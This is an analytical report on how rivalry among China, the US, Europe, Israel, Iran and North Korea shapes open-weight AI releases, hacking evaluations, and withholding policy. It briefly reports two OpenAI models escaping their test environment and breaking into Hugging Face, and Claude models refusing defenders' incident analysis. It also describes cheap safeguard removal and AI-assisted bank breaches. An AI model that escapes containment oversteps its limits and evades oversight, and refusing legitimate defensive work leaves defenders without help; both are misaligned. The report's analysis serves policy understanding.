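# How rivalry among China, the United States, Iran, North Korea, Israel and Europe shapes AI openness and regulation

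## What open model weights are and how state rivalry bears on them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the parameters learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users can only send it requests. Companies choose between the two mainly for commercial reasons. Governments care about the choice because a rival state's army, firms and hackers can use an open-weight model as freely as anyone else. By late 2026 the strongest closed models came from the United States and the strongest open-weight models from China, so arguments about openness had largely become arguments about national advantage.

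### What a developer publishes

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training exposes the network to enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when it makes mistakes. The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and the code needed to run them is short by comparison.

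In early November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at any one step, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up roughly 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk, but running the model takes more than one server full of AI chips.

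People often call such releases "open source", which overstates what they contain. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient from models nobody outside the company can use to models anyone can download under various licences. Full open source would also include the training data and training code, so that an outsider could rebuild the model as well as use it. Hardly any developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. One exception is a public consortium in Switzerland, which released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

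The missing data and code are a real loss for scientists, but they matter much less to a state that wants to use or modify a rival's model, because it needs only the weights. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. The American company Meta explicitly ruled out military use in the licence for its open-weight models, but users in China allegedly put them to military use anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

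### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a model's weights are on thousands of machines in dozens of countries, deleting the original file does not remove the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them. This description is somewhat more credible because the framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own leading models.

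The developer also gives up the means of responding to abuse. If a criminal group uses a closed model to write malicious software, the provider can notice the pattern, close the group's account and change the model for every user at once. When the group runs a downloaded model, the developer can't see how it is used, has no account to close, and can only offer a corrected version that the group has no reason to install.

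Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A provider of a closed model can run its filters on its own servers, where users cannot change or remove them. Anyone who downloads a model decides whether to run outside filters, so the only safeguard built into the weights is the tendency to refuse that the model learned in training.

Fine-tuning can change that tendency. It means training an existing model further to alter what it does or refuses to do. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to answer questions about weapons. Tse and colleagues note that even ordinary, harmless training data can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

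Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts what happened in July 2026 after two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's closed Claude models, which refused much of the work because it resembled an attack. The staff then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The case suggests that openness can help American defenders as well as attackers and foreign rivals.

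### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute means the chips and running time needed to train or operate a model. The compute to train a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing the weights gives others the result of that training, but they must still supply the compute to run the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, which is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals but less so about states.

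An export control is a law requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls, aimed mainly at China, on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The US Commerce Department also keeps a list, called the Entity List, of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student learns to imitate it. This doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a competitor with only an account can copy some of a closed model's ability. Keeping weights secret is therefore only a partial defence.

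### The six powers

**The United States** leads in closed models and chips. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its main ranking in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Washington can withhold them from other countries. American firms also publish model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Amazon released Ergo in December 2026.

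**China** leads in open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations publishing powerful models in late 2025. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and they publish for several reasons, including commercial ones. They don't publish every model, however. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely downloaded, offered its large Qwen3-Max only through its own servers.

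**Europe** has gone furthest in passing binding AI law. "Europe" here means the European Union, with the United Kingdom and France named where they act alone. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out ways to meet them. Europe regulates far more leading models than it builds. The French company Mistral was the only European developer in Meinhardt and colleagues' list of the 25 top-scoring open models of December 2025. The United Kingdom had no law aimed at open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field in mid-2025, but its government's AI Security Institute was already evaluating advanced models.

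**Israel's** forces have used AI software to help select targets in Gaza. The evidence on Israel therefore comes from an actual war, while for most other states it comes from plans and doctrine.

**Iran** is under American sanctions and, since September 2025, restored United Nations sanctions. It cannot legally buy advanced American chips, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their services there.

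**North Korea** has been under UN sanctions since 2006 over its nuclear weapons programme, and its government lets very few citizens use the global internet. A downloadable model is one of the few advanced AI products that suppliers cannot withhold from North Korea or Iran.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A published model's value to any of these states depends partly on how close it is to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this distance in days. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and looks back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

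| Model, on 3 December 2026 | Access | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open weights | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo (Amazon, US) | Open weights | 323 | 177 |

So the best downloadable model was about three months behind, and the best American one about six. The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily over the years either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own capability index, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January.

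Such figures probably make open models look somewhat better than they are. Public benchmark questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune models to them. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that 60% of it relied on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best open model and the closed leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also included different and harder tasks, so the private material may not explain the whole increase. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models lagged further on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking skills.

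Three months is therefore best read as the low end of a range that extends to perhaps ten months, depending on the task. The range covers only publicly available models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

How far open models trail the leader also depends on very few decisions. The 12-point gap in October counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, though Moonshot had only promised to release its weights. The best models that people could download that day were 26 points behind the leader and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker Anthropic model. Moonshot closed more than half of that gap eight days later by releasing K3.1 Pro's weights.

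### Three questions about rivalry

State rivalry raises three political questions about these technical facts. The first is what rivals gain from openness. That depends partly on substitutes, meaning other ways to get a comparable capability when a given model is withheld. A government that persuades its own companies to keep their weights private may achieve very little if rivals can download a foreign model of similar strength. Analysts therefore speak of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what was already possible with other available tools. A release can be dangerous in absolute terms and still have a small marginal risk, and many disagreements about openness depend on whether the speaker means absolute or marginal risk.

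Rivalry also changes the rules that states set. Fear of falling behind can lead a government to drop safety requirements for its own developers. It may also add restrictions on foreign products because it fears a rival's. States that import their AI are also concerned with AI sovereignty, which is the ability to build, run and govern AI without depending on a foreign supplier. Open weights help in one respect, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs on domestic machines, but the importing state still depends on foreign developers for the next version and usually on foreign chips.

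It is also unclear whether rivals can agree on anything, though they do share some interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders and nobody can undo a release. But an agreement to hold back dangerous models would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying, and weights are far easier to copy and hide than missiles. A more modest step would be an incident channel, a direct line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. This would require much less trust and leave each state free to publish whatever it likes.

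## What a rival state gains from published weights

People who worry about foreign powers using open weights tend to treat three claims as one: that a state can put a published model to military or intelligence use, that states have done so, and that this gave them something they would otherwise have lacked. There is very good evidence that states can use published models this way but only patchy evidence that they have, partly because a state running a model on its own machines has no reason to tell anyone. Whether any state gained something it would otherwise have lacked must mostly be inferred, and the answer differs a lot among the six powers.

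### From download to operation

Almost nothing can stop a state from getting the weights of a published model. Hugging Face could refuse connections from Iran, but anyone elsewhere can download the weights and pass them on. Licences do little to stop a state either. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, which allows any use, including military ones. The main constraint is the developer's own decision about when to publish. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks before publishing them, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

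Hardware is an obstacle, though a smaller one than the size of the models suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网. Operators can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, or 1,400 gigabytes in total. Nvidia's H200, a widely used data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fit on ten chips with only 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling and the number of users. Since servers usually hold eight such chips, the practical minimum is two servers with sixteen chips.

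Needing sixteen chips would constrain only two of the six powers, Iran and North Korea, which cannot legally buy them. American, European and Israeli agencies can. China is short of advanced chips for training frontier models and serving millions of customers, but a Chinese military laboratory that wants two servers can find them. It can also use domestic hardware from Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* says China's AI infrastructure relies on. Trend Micro describes North Korea's AI infrastructure as illicit or Russian-aided.

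Even for those two, the main problem is scale. Smugglers can move two servers far more easily than two thousand. Two servers could support a team of analysts or a modest number of agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software tools), but not a national programme. An operator without enough AI chips can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, though the model will then answer much more slowly.

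A state also doesn't need the largest model. Sivesind puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters, so at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 372 gigabytes and fit on three of the same chips. GLM-5.3 may need only two, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports 320 billion parameters for what appears to be that model.

The work needed to adapt the model depends on the task. The published version is often good enough for summarising documents or writing code. A specialised job may call for fine-tuning, which needs more memory than running the model, as well as suitable data and skilled staff. Data is probably the harder part. An intelligence service might have decades of intercepted messages, but its staff would have to select and clean them before using them for training.

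Safeguards barely slow any of this down. In a joint report published in late 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of compute, which any government could afford, including North Korea's. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that safeguards hardly interfered with the institute's own hacking tests.

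A rival state can run a model with published weights offline, which it can't do with a foreign closed model. Its analysts can then use the model on classified documents without disclosing them to a foreign company, as they would by sending them to that company's server. This is an advantage even if the model isn't the best in the world.

The obstacle to using a rival's weights offline is a lack of trust in them. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and a Chinese or Iranian officer has just as much reason to distrust American weights. No existing test can rule out hidden behaviour in a model of this size. A careful service would therefore not connect a foreign model to any system that acts on its output unchecked, which limits the model's uses.

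Building the model into an operation is the hardest step to observe from outside, and probably the hardest for most states to carry out. To use a model in an intelligence system or a hacking campaign, staff have to connect it to databases and software, catch its mistakes and persuade commanders to rely on it. Hackers also need servers that investigators can't easily trace and a way into the target. A shortage of skilled people could stop a state at this step. Weights alone don't solve that shortage, though free software built around the models now does some of the work.

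So the first claim holds. Any of the six powers could take a published model through all five steps, though Iran and North Korea could do so only on a smaller scale.

### ChatBIT and Meta's Llama

The best-known evidence that a military has tried to use published weights comes from China. In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a paper from that June in which six Chinese researchers explained how they had built a tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. The six worked at three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The tool was meant to help gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions.

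Accounts differ on which Llama model ChatBIT used. Some copies of Pomfret and Pang's story have "Llama 2" and others just "Llama". GZERO Media says it was Llama 2, released in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Either way, the model was about a year old when the paper appeared. By the time the public heard of ChatBIT, Meta had released Llama 3.2.

Evidence of ChatBIT's performance is limited. The researchers reported that it beat some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, according to EM360Tech's *Chinese researchers used Meta Llama to develop AI model for military use* (2024). Later accounts misstated this claim, including Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*, which reports that ChatBIT itself achieves about 90% of GPT-4's capabilities. The researchers didn't explain how they had measured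 performance or say whether anyone in the PLA had put the tool into service.

The small amount of data is also a reason for doubt. Meta trained the underlying model on at least a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A hundred thousand dialogues are a tiny addition to that. They could teach a model military vocabulary and the style of answer an officer expects, but probably not much new ability. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, made much the same point to Reuters. She had an interest in playing the case down, but the difference in the amount of data supports her point.

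Meta officially replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also argued that a single outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

The first part amounts to an admission that the policy could not be enforced, since six researchers ignored it and published a paper about their work. The second part is a better argument, but only against the claim that China gained something it lacked. By the time of the paper, Chinese companies had published models of similar size, such as Baichuan-13B and Alibaba's Qwen-14B, and the researchers could presumably have built ChatBIT on one of those instead of Llama.

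The argument that the model was outdated is much weaker as reassurance about openness in general. Nothing about the researchers' approach tied them to an old model. In July 2024, a month after their paper was dated, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which was close behind the best closed models. A military laboratory with a few servers could have repeated the work with that model. ChatBIT shows that researchers working for the PLA were willing and able to fine-tune American weights, but it provides very little evidence of what a well-funded team could do with a current model.

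### What downloadable models can do in hacking tests

Governments have published more careful measurements of open models' hacking ability than of any other capability that interests states. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute, used two kinds of test to compare two open-weight models from China with earlier closed models.

In the narrower evaluation, each model tried 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of compiled software does. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed skills that usually take a person ten years or more in the field to develop. Models got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

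The broader test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model generally made ten attempts without human help, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on separate tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of a network run |
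|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
| V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

AISI concluded from these results that the leading open models were four to seven months behind on hacking. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. Barry's separate estimate is at the upper end of the new range.

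The seven-month figure is less solid than the four-month one because it rests on a handful of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run ministry or bank. But a state with a serious hacking programme would make a special effort to get the best out of the open models, which AISI did not.

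The costs may matter as much as the lag. A network run with either Claude Opus model cost about $85. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker who can buy about 45 attempts for the price of one doesn't need the best model. But these costs are based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. A state running the weights itself pays for chips and electricity instead. Each hacking run also uses an enormous number of tokens, so slow, improvised hardware would hamper hackers much more than an analyst who can wait overnight for a summary.

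The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), got nearly the same result for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and finds its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed. The agreement between the two institutes makes the measurement more credible, though they may well have used similar methods.

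Stronger open models followed within weeks. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, scoring 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai, formerly known as Zhipu, then released GLM-5.3. The House committees report that NIST identified the company's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

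The committees also cite an unnamed American AI developer, which reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model from April 2026 that the company had considered too dangerous for general release. Neither the developer nor the committees are neutral, because American companies compete with Zhipu and the committees want restrictions on Chinese models. An independent test of the claim would be useful.

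Still, the timing is plausible. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. If the American developer is right, an open model repeated that jump on this one skill in about five months, which is within AISI's range. Sivesind reported in early July that GLM-5.2 already performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model, but that comparison covered only targeted tests of detecting flaws, which is just one part of an attack.

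### The South Korean bank breaches

Between late September and early October 2026, an attacker used models of this kind to break into a series of South Korean banks and other lenders. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least 68,000 people were affected at seven or more institutions. Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for about 40,000 of them and Shinhan Bank for about 25,000, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

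The financial damage is hard to judge. Park (2026) reports in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3%, or 20 trillion won, in the 11 days after 30 September. Deposits also move for ordinary reasons at the end of a quarter, so the breaches probably didn't cause the whole drop.

Much of what is public about the method comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company that found the attacker's servers. The attacker had left directories open to the public, and Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, describes their contents. The main tool was ARTEX, a new open-source program from China that uses a language model to find weaknesses in systems and break into them. Security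 testers use such programs with their clients' permission. The attacker got into one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check on applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work.

ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so using it doesn't prove that Claude did the hacking. But Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude to help find Korean Telegram groups where stolen data could be sold.

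CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user had asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher living in Maoming, Guangdong province. The same user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). In early October, South Korean police were still considering both a lone attacker and an organised group, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had found hid the attacker's tracks.

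None of this points to a government. Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that the Telegram name from the résumé also appeared in a suspected attack on a Chinese payment platform, which would be a strange target for someone working for Beijing. It also reports CrowdStrike's warning that the available information can't definitively identify anyone.

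The attacker probably never downloaded DeepSeek's weights, which makes the breaches a much weaker early warning about Chinese open-weight models than the House committees suggest. CrowdStrike thought the attacker likely reached the model through a reseller of hosted access, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). Openness may have helped indirectly, since any company can host a published model and sell access without the developer's permission. But if the reseller passed requests on to DeepSeek's own servers, the published weights played no part.

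The case tells us more about the skill hacking now requires than about the value of published weights. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said after the breaches that AI had made it possible to hack easily "even without specialized skills". If one careless person with a free tool and hosted models could get into several banks within days, a state's hackers could presumably do at least as much with the same tool and a model on their own servers. They would also leave less evidence for a company like CrowdStrike to find.

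### Whether states gained something they lacked

A campaign that came to light in June 2026 is better evidence of state use. The security company Hunt.io found it while tracking known attack servers, according to thenote.app's *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Deepwatch, another security company, attributes the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators. The operators attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and were preparing phishing against American government bodies. They used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Gurucul's *Suspected Chinese Operators Target Government and Financial Systems in Four Countries* (2026) adds that DeepSeek helped to develop exploits.

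Together with ChatBIT, this makes it fairly likely that people working for at least one state have used models whose weights are public. But it doesn't show that publishing the weights helped them. Hackers can use DeepSeek over the internet without downloading it, and because DeepSeek is a Chinese company, a Chinese agency could very likely get its model even if the weights weren't public. The operators also relied on an American product whose weights have never been public. A government trying to stop this campaign would have got more help from Anthropic's account records than from any rule about publishing models.

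Proving that a published model gave a state something it lacked would require showing that an operation depended on that model and that no substitute would have worked. No public case meets that standard. CrowdStrike's broader finding also points to modest gains so far. Attackers had mostly used AI to speed up existing techniques and had seldom created new ones, the company concluded, according to NTD's *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build, Cybersecurity Firm Says*. Speed can still matter a great deal to a service with more targets than staff. But the finding rests largely on attacks from 2025, before the April 2026 jump in hacking ability.

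The likely gain from published weights depends on the models each state can already use. For China, it was probably largest in 2023 and early 2024, when American companies published some of the best downloadable models. By late 2026 the best ones were Chinese, and a PLA laboratory had little reason to want American weights. The United States has stronger closed models, so Chinese weights offer its agencies low cost and freedom from refusals more than new ability. European and Israeli agencies can buy access to the American models. For them, the main advantages of a downloaded model are that it can work on secret files and that no foreign company or government can cut it off.

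Iran and North Korea stand to gain the most. They have no comparable models, and the leading American suppliers won't serve them. Running a downloaded model on a few smuggled chips would give them roughly the hacking ability that the best American models had four to seven months earlier. The obvious alternatives to downloading are false accounts and resellers like the one in the South Korean case, but both leave traces with a supplier who can cut them off.

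There is little public evidence that either state has taken this route. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a finding by the South Korean security company Genians that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, deployed language models and coding assistants locally. This may mean the group ran published weights, but a tool on a local machine can still call a hosted model.

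The lack of evidence that states have gained from published weights is only weak evidence that they haven't. Investigators learned about the South Korean and Hunt.io campaigns from servers that the attackers had failed to secure, and about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. A careful intelligence service that ran a downloaded model on an isolated network would need no account with a supplier and would leave no prompts on anyone else's machine. Known cases therefore over-represent careless hackers and academics, and the states with the most to gain from published weights also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about using them.

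## Whether withholding weights delays rival states

Keeping a model's weights private delays only those who can't get a comparable model some other way. A large state may need a few months to build or copy a substitute. A volunteer who maintains widely used software and would have used the weights to find security flaws may be unable to do either. Critics therefore argue that withholding weights can delay defenders for longer than the governments it targets. That depends on how quickly each group finds a substitute, which nobody has measured directly.

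A state has five main ways to replace a model whose weights a foreign company withholds.

| Route | What the state gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developing its own model | Full control, including of later versions | Compute, data and skilled staff |
| Stealing the weights | The model itself, perhaps before release | The developer's security |
| Distilling a hosted model | Some of its skills, in a model the state controls | Needs many queries and a capable student model |
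| Buying access through intermediaries | Use of the original model | The provider can notice and cut it off |
| Downloading another country's release | A somewhat weaker model to keep | The foreign developer may stop publishing |

These routes don't all serve the same purposes. An intelligence agency may be able to buy access to the best model on sale through a reseller, but it can safely use only its own model on secret files, and that model may fail at the hardest tasks.

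### Marginal risk as a method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this reasoning into a method. They proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, measured against closed models and older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps. For a model that writes fraudulent emails, an analyst would:

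1. specify who might attack whom, and how;
2. estimate how much email fraud happens without open models;
3. examine how well spam filters and other defences already cope;
4. show what the open model adds;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies, they found only weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, they argued that experience with earlier technology suggested a low marginal risk. That judgement needs reassessing because, by 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, and open models were only months behind on hacking.

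The method works better for a single release than for a series, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. An American and a Chinese developer could each truthfully say that its latest model adds little risk beyond what the other has published, while publicly available models become steadily more dangerous. A single figure for marginal risk to society can also hide large differences in how a release affects a foreign army, a criminal and a hospital.

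### Commey's model of who waits

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works out the delay separately for each group of potential users. The model starts with a laboratory that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for substitutes, and so do the many scattered defenders who maintain and protect software. A third group, opportunistic attackers, mostly can't look for substitutes, and it grows when access is easy.

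Each searcher's waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long the search has already lasted. The rate λ (lambda) sets that chance, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Rates from independent routes add, so a state with a rate of 0.5 per year from distillation and 0.45 from its own research has a total rate of 0.95.

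Commey then calculates how much access each group can expect under restriction, counting early access as more valuable than late access. The discount rate ρ (rho) sets how fast the value falls. Someone who gets a substitute after T years has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over all possible waiting times gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

The baseline sets ρ at 0.35. Adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ of 0.95, an average wait of 1.05 years, and defenders at a rate of 0.70, an average wait of 1.43 years. Access, A, is therefore 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, for adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90, for defenders. With the model available from the first day, A would be 1/0.35, or 2.86, for both groups, so restriction lowers A by 0.77 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Because A always rises with λ, restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders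 whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

But more access doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because a hostile agency could do more damage with a year's access than defenders could prevent with a year of their own. Commey therefore also derives a threshold for λ above which publishing the weights is better than controlling access.

To find it, suppose first that the adversary would never get a substitute, so that release causes all the harm the adversary could do with the model. Release also has other effects. It helps defenders and ordinary users, but it also helps opportunistic attackers and can't be reversed. Let θ (theta) be the share of the adversary's harm that remains after subtracting the net benefit of these other effects. The threshold is

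λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

If the other benefits of release offset half of the harm, θ is 0.5 and λ* is 0.35, so release is better if the adversary would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If they offset only a tenth, λ* is 3.15, and release is better only if the average wait is under four months. If the other effects of release are harmful on balance, there is no threshold, and control is better even against an adversary who would get a substitute immediately.

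### When release favours the adversary

Governments often want to know who will have gained most from a release by a particular date. In the mathematical model, releasing an AI model's weights adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the AI model is to that group and λ is the rate at which the group would otherwise obtain the same capability. The group would probably have obtained the rest of q anyway.

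Commey gives two cases in which adversaries gain more from a model's release than defenders do. In the first, adversaries find substitutes slowly (λ = 0.2) and defenders find them quickly (λ = 1.5). After a year, release has added 0.82 to adversaries' capability and 0.22 to defenders', a ratio of about 3.7. In the second, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders (λ = 2 against 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so they still gain slightly more (0.68 against 0.61).

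The baseline also favours adversaries over short periods. In it, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), before counting any extra benefit from many defenders working at once. Three months after release, adversaries have gained 0.87 and defenders 0.80. Defenders overtake adversaries after about seven months and are ahead by 0.47 to 0.43 at the end of the first year. Two officials could therefore accept the same inputs and still disagree about release because one is preparing for a crisis this winter and the other for the next several years.

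If a state already has an adequate substitute for a model, withholding the model's weights doesn't affect the state's capability. The policy can still be worthwhile because it stops other attackers or avoids an irreversible loss, but a government can't justify it as a way to delay that state.

### Four release policies and 2,048 settings

Commey also compares four policies in a more detailed simulation. The laboratory can control access permanently, give selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, publish at once with safeguards, or publish at once with minimal restrictions. The simulation treats a large gap between attackers and defenders as disproportionately harmful. Commey varies thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and records which policy scores best in each.

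| Policy | Score at the baseline | Share of settings won | Share won with wider bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and didn't estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. They also depend heavily on the bounds set for the inputs. Controlled access is the best option in 7.7% of settings with narrow bounds and 32.3% with wide ones, where it almost ties with safeguarded release. The 43.6% is therefore weak evidence for open weights, because it mostly reflects Commey's choice of bounds.

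The comparisons within the simulation are more informative. Controlled access comes out best in 25.3% of settings in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. Opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect. Controlled access comes out best in 2.5% of settings in the quarter where such misuse is lowest, and in 38.2% where it is highest. So even in a model built around the substitution argument, how quickly states catch up matters less than how many small attackers a release would enable.

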